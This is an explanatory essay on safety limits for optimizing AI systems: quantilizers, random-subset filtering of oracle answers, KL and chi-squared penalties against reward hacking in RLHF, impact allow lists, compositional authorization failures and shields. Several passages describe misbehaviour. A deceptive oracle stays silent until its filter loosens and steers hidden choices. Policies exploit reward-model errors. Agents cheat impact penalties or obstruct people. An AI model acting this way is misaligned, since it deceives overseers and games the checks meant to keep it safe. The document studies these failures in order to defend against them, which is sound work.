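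Balkanski and Singer, whose work Qian and colleagues review, constructed a family of bowl-shaped functions with values between 0 and 1. The minimum of such a function is easy to compute when the whole function is known, and a surrogate can learn to predict the function's values well on average. Yet no method that uses a reasonable number of random samples can guarantee a result much closer than 0.5 to the minimum, because the samples provide information about almost every point except the ones that determine where the minimum is.

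Qian and colleagues prove that in several settings it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate along the path the search takes. This helps explain why Trabucco and colleagues were right to train on the designs their search reached. It is another reason to restrict the domain, since if the search can't leave a well-understood region, the surrogate only needs to be accurate there.

They then built a method that learns from plausible search paths. Its average rank across five standard tasks was 3.1, the best of the 25 methods compared, but no method won every task, which would have given an average of 1.0. The benchmarks score designs on properties such as a protein's brightness and don't measure whether a design would hurt anybody. Kim and colleagues list more realistic benchmarks and better estimates of a surrogate's uncertainty among the field's open problems.

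Another improvement is to train surrogates to rank designs correctly instead of predicting their exact scores. Suppose three designs are truly worth 1, 2 and 3. A surrogate that predicts 11, 12 and 13 is far off but still ranks the best design first, while one that predicts 1, 2.6 and 2.5 has small errors but ranks the wrong design first. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026) prove advantages for ranking in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, and their method outperformed twenty others. Ranking isn't enough for safety limits, though, because a wing's designers need to know whether the load on it is below the limit. If a surrogate ranks every wing correctly but underestimates all the loads, designers who rely on it would approve wings that break.

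Lyu and colleagues find that the main source of error is the mismatch between the old designs and the nearly optimal ones. They show that when the two are too far apart, no offline method can avoid being overoptimistic. Designers then have to settle for a design closer to the old ones or run new tests.

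## Limiting how far the search departs from a trusted source

The distance limit for glider wings either allows or rejects each candidate. Designers can instead limit how much more often a system makes a given choice than a trusted source would. The source might be a record of what people do, if most of it is harmless. The system can then favour high-scoring choices, but choices that people almost never make remain rare.

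### Bits of unnaturalness

Taylor proposed a way to measure this in *Learning a concept using only positive examples*, where she discusses the burrito problem. Let $b(x)$ be the probability that the trusted distribution produces candidate $x$, and $f(x)$ the probability that the system does. The system's *bits of unnaturalness* are

$$n = \max_x \log_2 \frac{f(x)}{b(x)}$$

Each bit doubles the largest ratio between how often the system makes a particular burrito and how often the trusted source makes it. If the largest ratio is eight, then $n = 3$.

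A guarantee about harm follows directly. By definition, $f(x) \le 2^n b(x)$ for every candidate. Let $c(x)$ be the harm that a candidate does, which can be any number from zero up. Multiplying both sides by $c(x)$ and adding over all the candidates gives

$$\sum_x f(x)\,c(x) \le 2^n \sum_x b(x)\,c(x)$$

So a system with 3 bits of unnaturalness does at most eight times as much expected harm as the trusted source. This bound holds for every possible $c$, so the designers don't need to know which candidates are harmful or why. They only need to believe the source's average harm is low.

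A system can stay within the range of things the source could produce and still choose something dangerous. A distribution learned from example burritos gives almost everything some tiny probability, including a burrito full of dangerous nanomachines. Suppose the designers sample from this distribution but discard any burrito their printer can't make. If the only printable burritos are the ones with nanomachines, the printer is certain to make one. If the learned distribution gave those burritos a combined probability of $10^{-30}$, discarding the rest makes them $10^{30}$ times as likely, which is about 100 bits of unnaturalness. A printer that could make one natural burrito in a thousand would add only 10 bits.

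### Quantilizers

Taylor then used the idea to design an agent. A *quantilizer* ranks the candidates by score and picks at random from the top fraction $q$ of the trusted distribution, keeping their relative probabilities. Each candidate becomes at most $1/q$ times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution, so expected harm rises by at most the same factor. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary by the research institute where Taylor worked, suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to take them.

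Suppose people do something disastrous in one decision out of a million, and a quantilizer chooses from the highest-scoring 1% of what they do. Even if every disaster falls in that 1%, the risk is at most 1 in 10,000. If disasters are no more common among high-scoring actions than elsewhere, the risk stays at one in a million. An agent that always takes the highest-scoring action would cause a disaster every time if that action were disastrous.

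In the earlier worked example, the block list's winner was unsafe 22% of the time. A quantilizer that treats every admitted candidate as equally likely and picks from the top 1% returns an unsafe one about 0.4% of the time, but its average score is 2.67 instead of 4.86. With a hundred times as many candidates in the same proportions, the maximizer's risk rises to 65%, while the quantilizer's stays at 0.4%.

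If the designers can sample from the trusted distribution, they can build a similar agent using best-of-N sampling with N = 100. A candidate must be drawn to be chosen, so its probability of being chosen is at most 100 times its probability under the trusted distribution, the same limit as for a 1% quantilizer. In the worked example, the average score would be about 2.5, a little below the quantilizer's.

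No method with the same guarantee has a higher expected score than a quantilizer. A guarantee that covers every possible kind of harm must cover a harm that only one candidate causes, so no candidate can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it is under the trusted source. A quantilizer maximizes the expected score within that limit by making the highest scorers $1/q$ times as likely.

One objection to agents that aim for "good enough" is that they might build a maximizer to do the work, since that would be very effective. MIRI answers that a quantilizer avoids this if its trusted source rarely delegates to maximizers. That is right, but it depends on how rarely people actually do this. If one human plan in a thousand hands the job to a powerful optimizer, a 1% quantilizer might do so 10% of the time.

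The choice of source also affects which failures quantilizing can prevent. *When to use quantilization*, a 2019 post by Ryan Carey, considers a teacher who both demonstrates a task and writes the reward. The teacher may forget to penalise some failures, but Carey assumes that these won't include mistakes the teacher often makes. Quantilizing protects against forgotten failures that are rare in the demonstrations, but offers little protection against a harm that is common there and also scores well.

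### Many choices in a row

The guarantee weakens when an agent makes many choices. With $k$ independent choices, the probability of a particular sequence can rise by a factor of up to

$$\left(\frac{1}{q}\right)^k$$

Suppose a disaster requires three particular actions in a row, each of which people take 1% of the time. By chance, they would take all three one time in a million. If each action makes up the top 1% at its step, a quantilizer takes all three every time. The guarantee allows this because each action can become 100 times more likely, and $100^3$ is a million.

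Harm from single actions is much less of a problem. If each of 100 choices carries a risk of at most 1 in 10,000, the total risk is at most 1%. People making the same 100 choices would run a total risk of about 1 in 10,000, so the optimizer's risk is still at most about 100 times theirs.

Designers can restore the original guarantee by treating the whole sequence as one choice and sampling from the top 1% of complete plans, but the agent then has to evaluate complete plans before it starts. If the agent instead made ten separate choices that shared the same factor of 100 equally, each could raise probabilities by a factor of only about 1.6. It would then be picking from the top 63% each time, barely better than copying people.

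Taylor worried about a subtler version in which one system makes many burritos. No single burrito is very unnatural, but a large batch reveals most of the distribution $f$ the system uses, and $f$ itself could carry a dangerous message. She suggested also limiting how unnatural the process that produces $f$ can be.

The paralysis Taylor warned about also affects quantilizers. If people would use a new cooking technique once in a billion meals, a 1% quantilizer can use it at most once in ten million, however good and harmless it is. Taylor had no clear way to decide which departures from the natural distribution are safe.

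Butterfly effects cause a stranger problem, because even making a burrito might slightly change the course of history, for better or worse. Suppose half of all burritos eventually do 1,000 units of good and the other half do 1,000 units of harm. Making one at random does no net harm on average, but its expected harm, ignoring the good, is 500 units. One bit of unnaturalness is enough to rule out all the good burritos. Expected harm then doubles to 1,000, the most the guarantee allows, with no good to offset it. An agent would need extraordinary foresight to do this on purpose. But ordinary human choices can also turn out very good or very bad, and MIRI lists such cases among the situations where quantilizers do poorly.

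These problems help explain why GreaterWrong's *Quantilization*, a reference page on the subject, describes quantilizers as more a theoretical tool than a practical design.

### Searching a random subset

Quantilization relies on the agent picking honestly at random. *How to safely use an optimizer* considers an oracle that is extremely good at finding answers but may secretly pursue another goal. Its users can check whether an answer is good enough, but they can't tell whether the oracle chose it to serve that other goal.

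The proposal is to allow only a random subset of answers. The users pick a random hash function, which turns each possible answer into a number from 0 to $m-1$, and accept only answers whose number is 0. This admits about one answer in $m$. Anybody can quickly check whether an answer is allowed without writing out the whole list.

Let $S$ be the set of answers that are good enough, and $D$ the dangerous answers among them. The chance that any dangerous answer gets through is at most

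$$\frac{|D|}{m}$$

because each has a $1/m$ chance and there are $|D|$ of them. On average, $|S|/m$ good-enough answers remain. The chance that none remains is at most $m/|S|$, provided the hash function treats each pair of answers independently.

Suppose a trillion answers are good enough and 1,000 of those are dangerous. With $m$ at 100 million, the chance that any dangerous answer survives is at most 1 in 100,000, however capable the oracle is. About 10,000 answers remain, and the chance that none survive is at most 1 in 10,000.

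This is an allow list whose entries nobody has vetted. It works by removing most of the oracle's freedom to choose. If $m$ is so large that only about one good-enough answer remains, the result is close to a random pick from $S$, much like the output of a quantilizer whose trusted distribution gives every answer equal probability.

Choosing $m$ is hard because nobody knows the size of either set. If the oracle gives no answer, users may be tempted to lower $m$ and try again. A deceptive oracle could exploit this by staying silent until $m$ is low enough to let a dangerous answer through. The post suggests comparing several oracles, but notes that they might all adopt the same strategy. A commenter adds that the choice between answering and staying silent conveys one bit per question.

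The writer Gwern disputes the assumption that dangerous answers are rare. Secure computer systems are hard to build, so most plans contain security holes unless somebody works to remove them. Gwern imagines asking an oracle for a plan to cure cancer, where every plan it produces sets up a database and leaves the default password in place, because changing it has nothing to do with cancer. Strangers find the database within hours and copy the oracle from the backups. Since every plan has this flaw, a random subset of the plans is as bad as the full set.

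The post's author agreed that unsafe side effects can be common, and said people should use the method only for goals where most good-enough answers don't have them. The author also thought removing an intelligent adversary was extremely useful on its own, since accidents and human hackers should be much easier to defend against. Keeping the oracle's computer off the internet would have prevented the leak.

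Gwern replied that even a little hidden selection matters when unsafe answers are common. The oracle might need only one binary choice, between a database program with a default password and one without. The author and another commenter pointed out that with two surviving answers, the oracle can only choose between two complete plans that survived by chance, so it can't choose whichever detail matters most.

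The method helps less as unsafe answers become more common. If half of all good-enough plans are unsafe, a random pick is unsafe 50% of the time. An oracle that picks an unsafe plan whenever it can will get one 75% of the time with two survivors and 99.9% of the time with ten. If one plan in a million is unsafe, ten survivors give it about a 1 in 100,000 chance. The method therefore protects well against rare sabotage, but designers need something else to deal with common mistakes.

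### Limits in language-model training

Developers of language models have used a related limit for years. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and training pushes the language model toward answers that the reward model scores highly. To stop the model from exploiting errors in those scores, developers usually deduct a penalty for departing from a reference model, typically the same model before this stage of training. The training maximises

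$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[U] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_0$ is the reference model, $U$ is the reward model's score and $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_x \pi(x)\log_2\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)}$$

This measure averages the same ratio over what the model writes, whereas Taylor's takes the largest value. A model can therefore make a few answers many times more likely while barely raising the average, as long as it still gives them rarely.

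Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, proved how badly this can go when the score's errors have heavy tails. There are then models with an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence that are no more useful than the reference model. For example, suppose the reference model's answers score above $x$ with probability $x^{-3}$, for $x$ from 1 upward, and the extreme scores are all errors. Here are two ways to raise the average score by about 15:

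| How often the model gives extreme answers | Their probability under the reference model | KL divergence | Bits of unnaturalness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of the time, scoring above 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 0.22 | 23 |
| 0.001% of the time, scoring above a million | 1 in a billion billion | 0.0004 | 43 |

The wilder answers add less KL divergence because the model needs fewer of them and behaves like the reference model the rest of the time. A hard cap on KL divergence wouldn't prevent these occasional wild answers, but a 1% quantilizer would, since it could raise an answer's probability from one in a billion to at most one in ten million.

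If the errors have light tails and are independent of an answer's true value, and that value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the best model's true value grow without limit. Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models of the time, and their scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text that one of the reward models would score unusually highly. A model that gave the highest-scoring text they found 1% of the time would have used about 19 bits of KL divergence to gain 0.026 points. So these reward models didn't seem to allow the catastrophe, but the search covered a tiny part of all possible text, and real errors are probably not independent of true value.

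A limit can also fail because the reference only approximates the source that people trust. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, analyse a reference model that imitates trusted people. In an unfamiliar situation, a good imitator can't be sure what those people would do, so it gives some probability to actions that they would never take. An agent can stay very close to the imitator and still take such actions far more often than those people would.

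Cohen and colleagues prove that after a simple event that has never happened before, a policy can nearly maximize reward while keeping a small KL divergence from an ideal imitator. The divergence is at most about the length of a short program that describes the objective, the event and one number. More training data helps extremely slowly, because simple new events keep happening. They also trained a language model against an imitative reference and found behaviour that was bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when uncertain, though nobody can yet build the ideal version.

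Quantilizers have the same weakness. If the trusted people never take an action, but a model of them gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance, a 1% quantilizer using that model might take it 10% of the time.

### Chi-squared limits

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence, the average of the ratio itself, minus 1:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\frac{\pi(x)}{\pi_0(x)} - 1\right]$$

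Chi-squared divergence has no logarithm, so it penalizes rare departures very heavily. In the heavy-tailed example, it is about 100,000 for the first model and 100 million for the second, so the wilder answers now receive a larger penalty.

A KL penalty normally compares the actions that two policies take in each situation, but Laidlaw and colleagues compare how often each policy reaches each combination of situation and action. The difference matters when small changes add up. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time looked close to the reference, but it took patients' blood sugar far outside the healthy range.

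Their theory starts from a score that is correlated with true reward under the reference policy. Average car speed, for example, is normally a good sign of short commutes. But self-driving cars trained to maximise average speed blocked the ramps onto a motorway, so traffic already on it moved fast while other drivers waited indefinitely. Let $r$ be the correlation and $g$ the gain in score over the reference policy, in standard deviations. The gain in true reward, also in standard deviations, is at least

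$$\frac{1}{r}\left(g - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

With $r = 0.8$, $g = 0.9$ and $\chi^2 = 1$, true reward improves by at least 0.375 standard deviations. If the same departure raised the score by only 0.5, the bound would be negative and would not guarantee any improvement. The result holds only if the new policy stays within situations that the reference policy sometimes reaches and actions it sometimes takes there.

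Laidlaw and colleagues tried this in five settings. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, where higher (or less negative) is better:

| Setting | Reference | No limit | KL, actions | Chi-squared, situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic rules | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Blood sugar (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
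| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 |
| Language model (RLHF) | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Without a limit, training did worse than the reference policy every time. The new limit did better than the usual one in every setting, but its advantage for the language model was smaller than the variation between runs. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, comparing actions is equivalent to comparing situations and actions, so only the switch to chi-squared could help there. The table shows each method with its best penalty size, chosen by true reward, which designers normally can't measure.

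Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the method didn't always keep agents where the guarantee applies. Some still reached combinations that the reference policy never visited, because the network that estimates the ratio had too little training. Training it longer greatly reduced this. Liu and colleagues also train the agent against the worst true reward that fits the known correlation, which leads to a tighter bound:

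$$r g - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - g^2}$$

For the numbers above, it guarantees 0.46 standard deviations instead of 0.375. Their agents had better worst-case results than the earlier method's while staying competitive on true reward. However, the worst-case figures exclude runs that reached unvisited combinations, where the true reward could be arbitrarily bad.

Most practical systems still use the KL penalty, according to *$f$-Divergence Regularized RLHF* (2026), which studies a broad family of alternatives. Some developers have dropped the limit altogether when simple rules can check the answers, as in mathematics. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) cites GLM-4.5 and Olmo as examples and explains that the KL penalty slows training and may not improve results.

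Their replacement penalises steepness and puts no limit on distance. It steers training away from sharp peaks in the score, where a small change in the model changes the reward a lot. They argue that errors in a reward model often produce such peaks. In their experiments this worked better than a KL penalty, including when the score came from another language model that the trained model could fool. The penalty does not protect against a broad, flat region where the score is wrong, and unlike a quantilizer, it does not limit how often the model does something the reference model almost never would.

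## Listing effects, and allowed steps that add up to harm

A list's coverage depends on whether its entries describe instructions, actions or effects. Suppose a company doesn't want its office robot to destroy paper records. If it bans the instruction "shred the files", the robot could still obey "put the files through the machine in the corner". A ban on using the shredder covers every wording, but the robot could still leave the files out in the rain. A ban on turning a readable record into an unreadable one covers all of these cases, provided the robot can tell when an action would have that effect.

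Allow lists have the same problem. "Carry the files to the archive" is a sensible entry for an allow list of actions, but it ruins the files when the archive is flooded. AI agents act through tool calls, which are requests to other software. Lian, Tsai and colleagues found in *From Denial to Detour* (2026) that refusals of such calls held best when they covered the effect as well as the call.

### An allow list of changes

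A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase that stands in its way. Its designers could penalize breaking vases, but they can't think of everything else it might damage. TurnTrout, in *Worrying about the Vase*, a 2018 post, proposes permitting a few kinds of change to the world and penalizing all others. (TurnTrout is the pen name of the AI safety researcher Alex Turner.)

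The agent divides what it observes into objects and keeps a set of probabilities for what each object is. Before it moves, it might give one object a 95% chance of being a vase and a 5% chance of being a pile of shards. Afterward, these might be 5% and 95%. A probability of 0.9 has moved from "vase" to "shards", and if that change isn't on the list, the agent pays a penalty proportional to 0.9. Its new reward is

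$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') - \text{Penalty}_W(s,s')$$

where $s$ and $s'$ are the states before and after action $a$, $R$ is the ordinary reward and $W$ is the list.

The designers can show the agent videos of acceptable behaviour instead of writing the list by hand, and the agent adds the changes it sees to the list. Each entry has a direction, so permitting "shards become a vase" doesn't permit the reverse. Some earlier measures of impact lacked this property. If an agent is penalized for how far the world's particles end up from where they would otherwise have been, it gets the same penalty for saving a vase as for breaking one. An agent rewarded for saving a vase might then collect the reward and break the vase, to return the world to how it would have been.

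The list can also block some ways of cheating. Suppose an agent has to follow a path of blue tiles and has a can of blue paint. An ordinary agent may paint red tiles blue to make a shortcut. An agent with the list is penalized for each tile it repaints, unless "red tile becomes blue tile" is on the list.

This method enforces an allow list with a penalty, which a large enough reward can outweigh. TurnTrout counts that as an advantage over a related method from Satinder Singh's laboratory, in which the list is a hard limit and the agent can ask a person about a few changes outside it. With a penalty, the agent can still act when every available option has some unlisted effect, but it may also accept serious damage if the reward is high enough.

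A version for less tidy worlds replaces categories with distances. The agent represents each object as a point, so that similar objects lie close together. If an object moves from $z_1$ to $z_2$, the penalty depends on the closest permitted change, which goes from $u$ to $v$:

$$\min_{(u,v)\in W}\big[d(z_1,u)+d(z_2,v)\big]$$

An agent that had seen somebody paint a red tile would receive only a small penalty for painting a green one. One commenter asked how a list could generalize across tile colours without also generalizing across traffic light colours, where it matters which colour changes into which. TurnTrout conceded that the agent might still receive some penalty for unfamiliar tiles.

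The test used 100 randomly generated grid worlds, none larger than five squares by five. The agents earned reward for reaching a goal square quickly and received no explicit penalty for breaking things. Their simulated sensors were noisy, with an average confidence of 80% in an object's true category. An ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases. At reasonable noise levels, the agent with the list completed every grid world without side effects. At higher noise levels, it failed up to 10 of the 100.

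So an agent can avoid damage that its reward doesn't cover. But the simulation supplied the objects and their categories, and identifying these is much of the difficulty in a real room.

### What a list of changes misses

Some effects don't change what an object is. If the robot passes a strong magnet over a hard drive, it erases the data, but the drive is still a drive, so the robot receives no penalty. TurnTrout didn't know how to represent such losses sensibly, even using distances instead of categories.

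An agent could also avoid the penalty by making an unlisted change gradually, because the method discounts small shifts in belief that may be sensor noise. An agent that doesn't understand that objects persist could avoid it too, if it starts something harmful, looks away, and treats the damaged object as a new one when it looks back.

The agent's categories may change as it learns. Suppose the list doesn't permit breaking up a tiled floor. If the agent later represents the floor as many separate tiles, removing one no longer counts as turning a floor into something else, so the list no longer protects the floor.

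A list that works can still leave people worse off than they need to be if it is incomplete, because it rules out some opportunities. TurnTrout warned that this could keep people in a tolerable but poor future. The agent could propose additions to the list, ideally without caring whether people approve them, so that it has no reason to manipulate anybody, but people might still approve a bad addition.

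The most serious failure is what TurnTrout calls clinginess, in which the agent has a reason to prevent unlisted changes even when other people would cause them. It might stop a child from taking apart a toy, or seal every object in the house in protective storage before starting work. Abram Demski considered this the most damning problem. A safeguard shouldn't make a well-behaved AI behave badly, but this one would give it a reason to reduce everybody's impact on the world.

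A natural fix is to penalize only changes that wouldn't have happened if the agent had done nothing. If the child would have taken the toy apart anyway, the agent isn't penalized. TurnTrout thought this would help only partly, because people react to what an agent does. Someone who sees that the robot has cleared the hall may decide to move a wardrobe through it and scratch the floor. The scratch wouldn't have happened without the robot, so the robot still has a reason to prevent it.

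Demski also pointed out that the designers have to decide how far into the future the penalty should apply. If it covers only immediate effects, the agent won't be penalized when every vase falls over just after it finishes. If it covers distant effects too, the agent may try to hold everything still. It might cure a patient's fatal disease and then kill the patient, because a living patient would go on to cause many unlisted changes.

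### The dispute over scale

TurnTrout was fairly confident that the method would help with short- and medium-term safety but doubted that it would work for far more capable systems. Demski took this to mean that the method might suit housecleaning robots but would stop helping somewhere before superintelligence. He suggested that such work shouldn't count as AI alignment research, because safeguards that stop today's systems from breaking vases could give people a false sense of security. He thought that every known measure of low impact causes new problems when an AI optimizes it very hard, and that the interesting task is to find one that doesn't.

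TurnTrout answered that little safety research solves a major problem in one attempt, and that a researcher drawn in by a practical method might learn from its failures how deep the problem is. TurnTrout added that nobody who took the larger risks seriously would switch on a superintelligence just because it had an allow list. Another commenter feared that excluding near-term work would turn two groups of researchers against each other. Demski later apologized for his tone and said he wouldn't have objected if the method had been presented as something interesting that doesn't work.

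They disagreed mainly about how to describe and prioritize the research. Neither thought the 2018 method would restrain a very strong optimizer, which matters more when choosing a safeguard.

A different objection was that people will want AI systems to do things like make money or win a war, which have enormous side effects. An AI would need a detailed model of human values to choose among those effects, and with such a model it wouldn't need a separate rule against side effects. TurnTrout replied that people may not know whether the model is right, so a second safeguard is still useful.

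### Safe steps, unsafe sequence

According to TurnTrout, people who accept a change from A to B and another from B to C should also accept A turning into C over time. That is reasonable for vases, but it can fail when a category leaves out an object's history. For example, a company might let an agent copy any file to plain text for backups and turn any plain text file into a web page for announcements. The agent could then publish a confidential contract by first copying it to plain text.

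The household robot can cause similar harm. Running a portable gas heater is safe in a ventilated room, and sealing the vents is safe when nothing is burning. But if the robot does both, in either order, the room can fill with carbon monoxide.

Judging whole sequences one by one is rarely practical. With 20 permitted actions and 10 steps, there are $20^{10}$ sequences, or about 10 trillion. Someone who has approved the 20 actions has judged almost none of these sequences, but an optimizer that searches for plans can choose any of them. The single-step masks described earlier help only if they account for what has already happened.

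A rule can do this by depending on the current state. For example, the robot may seal the vents only while the heater is off, and start the heater only while the vents are open. *LEANGUARD* (2026) applies such rules to AI agents that handle orders and refunds. It checks each call against a formal policy before allowing it. The policy can depend on the company's records, what the agent has shown the customer, and whether the agent has already attempted the operation.

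The steps can also be split between agents. One agent may lack access to sensitive data but have the authority to grant that access to another agent. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) proposes mapping which agents can influence each other and reviewing their combined permissions. The proposal is theoretical, and the paper illustrates it with an example company.

### What one run cannot reveal

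Pandey, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Local Allow, Global Deny*, study what a guard can detect when every step passes its own check. They define a *compositional authorization failure* as a run of an agent, or a pair of runs, in which each action is individually permitted but the whole violates a global policy. Their policy has five parts:

- **Intent:** the agent stays within the user's task.
- **Purpose:** what it discloses depends only on information that its purpose covers.
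- **Provenance:** its output doesn't draw on untrusted sources in forbidden ways.
- **Consent:** it shares no more than the user agreed to, counting all its disclosures together.
- **Delegation:** it uses borrowed authority only after checking that the authority is still valid.

A guard that tracks past actions can catch many of these failures. In one experiment, an agent running the open model Qwen3-30B handled a calendar whose owner had limited how much the agent could share in total. Every step was permitted, but without a guard the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. With a guard that compared each action with the declared purpose, it still exceeded the limit in 20 of 60. With a guard that kept a running total, it never did, and that guard blocked none of the 120 harmless control runs. A second model, Gemma-4, never exceeded the limit even without a guard.

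Suppose an assistant may tell colleagues when its user is free but may not reveal why the user is busy. The rule against revealing the reason is harder to enforce. In one run, the user has an ordinary meeting and the assistant offers slot 10. In another, the user has a confidential interview at the time of that meeting, and the assistant offers slot 11. The user is free at the same times in both runs, and either offer alone is fine. But if the reason the user is busy determines which slot the assistant offers, a colleague could learn something about that reason from the offer.

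For any two runs $t$ and $t'$, the rule is

$$\text{low}(t)=\text{low}(t') \ \text{and}\ D(\text{hi}(t))=D(\text{hi}(t')) \;\Rightarrow\; \alpha(\text{obs}(t))=\alpha(\text{obs}(t'))$$

Here $\text{low}$ is the task and other ordinary inputs, $\text{hi}$ is the sensitive information, and $D$ picks out the part of $\text{hi}$ that the agent may use, such as which slots are free. $\text{obs}$ is what the agent discloses, and $\alpha$ keeps the details that matter to the policy, such as which slots the agent offers. If two runs agree on everything the agent may use, they must also agree on what it discloses.

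The main theorem has a short proof. When a run is compared with itself, both sides of the rule always match, so no single run violates the rule. A guard that judges one run at a time and never raises a false alarm therefore can't flag any run and detects no violations of this rule. A more intelligent guard wouldn't help, because a single run doesn't contain the evidence of a violation.

The theorem rules out a guard that sees only one run and blocks every violation without false alarms. Such a guard can still block every violation if it blocks harmless runs too. For example, it could forbid all offers once the assistant has read why a slot is busy. A strict allow list normally works this way, excluding some harmless options to avoid missing harmful ones.

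Pandey and colleagues list three ways to detect these violations: accept false alarms, audit the agent offline with many paired tests, or compare runs while it is working. Comparison gives less certainty when an agent behaves partly at random, because the agent might offer different slots by chance. Finding a pattern then takes many runs, and no finite number of runs can settle every case.

Designers can also prevent the violation by giving the part of the system that writes the offer only the free and busy times, so the reasons can't influence it. This requires an extra run of the system and rules out any good use the assistant could have made of the reasons. I think this is the best option where practical, because it works like restricting a domain before a search and doesn't need a guard to recognize the violation.

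Their experiments agree with the theorem. Nine language models judged the calendar example one action at a time, 30 times each. Eight never blocked it. The ninth, Kimi-K2.6, blocked it three times but also blocked a harmless version once. When the same models saw both runs together, eight flagged the problem every time, and Llama-4-Maverick did so 17 times out of 30. None of the six published guard designs they reviewed compares runs.

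Evidence that agents leak information this way is weaker. An audit of Claude Sonnet 4.6 found no leak in 80 trials, which puts the rate below about 4% on that task with 95% confidence. In an early analysis, the software mistakenly counted a difference in wording as a leak, although the agent had offered the same slots in both conditions.

### Keeping a safe continuation available

Control theory, the study of how to steer systems such as aircraft and power stations, has a general solution for cases where a single run is enough to reveal the harm. It allows an action only if, whatever happens next, the agent will still have a safe way to continue.

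This is stricter than checking the next state. Suppose a thermostat can start the robot's gas heater at any time, and the foam used to seal the vents takes a day to remove. The rule "seal the vents only while the heater is off" then fails, because although the room is safe when the robot seals the vents, the thermostat may start the heater an hour later, while they are still sealed.

An *invariant set* makes the idea exact. It is a set of safe states that the agent can always remain inside. Let $F$ be the safe states, and let $\delta(s,a,e)$ be the state that follows $s$ when the agent does $a$ and the environment does $e$. A set $W$ within $F$ is invariant if

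$$\text{for every } s \in W \text{ there is an } a \text{ such that } \delta(s,a,e)\in W \text{ for every } e$$

The guard permits exactly those actions that keep the system in $W$ whatever the environment does. By the definition of $W$, at least one such action always exists. Each permitted action leads to another state with a permitted action, so safe steps now add up to a safe sequence of any length.

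Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain how to compute the largest such set by working backward. The method first marks the unsafe states as dangerous. It then marks every state in which, whatever the agent does, the environment could respond in a way that leads to a dangerous state, and repeats this step until there are no more states to mark. The remaining states form $W$, which they call the winning region.

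In one example, a delivery drone flies between buildings in a southwest wind. A square on the map is dangerous if, whichever way the drone steers, the wind could blow it into a wall or into another dangerous square. For a known map, the time needed to find the dangerous squares grows only in proportion to the map's size.

### A shield for a water tank

The shields introduced earlier use this method. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out and, when the inlet valve is open, between 1 and 2 litres flow in. To limit wear, the valve must stay in position for at least three seconds after each change. The tank must never overflow or run dry. A learning agent controls the valve and tries to save energy, without knowing in advance how the heater's energy use depends on the water level.

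1. The designers write the safety rules as an automaton, a simple machine that keeps track of what has happened so far. Here it remembers the valve's position and how recently it changed.
2. They write a second automaton describing what the tank might do, using only the ranges for inflow and outflow.
3. Software combines the two into a game between the agent and the environment. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
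4. It computes the winning region by working backward.
5. In each state, the shield permits the actions that are certain to lead to another state in the winning region.

The resulting shield doesn't let the agent open the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve stays open for three seconds and may let in 6 litres while nothing flows out, so a tank holding 94 litres can reach 100, which breaks the rule. Similarly, the shield doesn't let the agent close the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres, because the tank may lose 3 litres before the valve can open again.

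A guard that checked only one second ahead would let the agent open the valve at 97 litres, because the level can't pass 99 in that second. After another second it could reach 101, and the valve would not yet be allowed to close.

The shield needs a model, which can be crude as long as it includes everything the real system might do that matters for safety. The model can leave out probabilities and the heater's energy use. Given that model, the shield forbids as little as possible, because it blocks an action only when some environment that fits the model could cause a violation afterward. Any needless exclusions therefore come from the model being too cautious.

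A model that leaves something out is more dangerous, because the shield's guarantee no longer holds. If 3 litres a second could flow in and the model didn't allow for it, the tank could overflow after the agent opened the valve at 93. A shield also can't prevent outcomes the designers forgot to mark as unsafe, so an agent under a shield could still wipe the hard drive if nobody included the drive's contents in the model.

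The tank's shield took less than a second to compute. In a driving simulation, the agent with a shield never crashed, while the one without was still crashing at the end of training. Across all the tests, the shielded agents did at least as well as the others and usually learned faster. The test environments were small, though. Koenighofer and colleagues write that current methods can handle billions of states, but real applications may need far more.

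### When some risk is unavoidable

Designers can't rule out every drone collision, so they might use the kind of risk threshold described earlier, which assumes the safest possible behaviour after each action. Then allowed steps can again add up to harm. Koenighofer and colleagues describe a case where the chance of harm must stay below 10% over four steps, and the agent can take a risky action once without breaking that limit. The shield permits the action at every step because the agent could always behave safely afterwards.

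Suppose the risky action has a 6% chance of causing harm. An agent that takes it four times runs a total risk of

$$1-0.94^4 \approx 22\%$$

although the shield approved every step.

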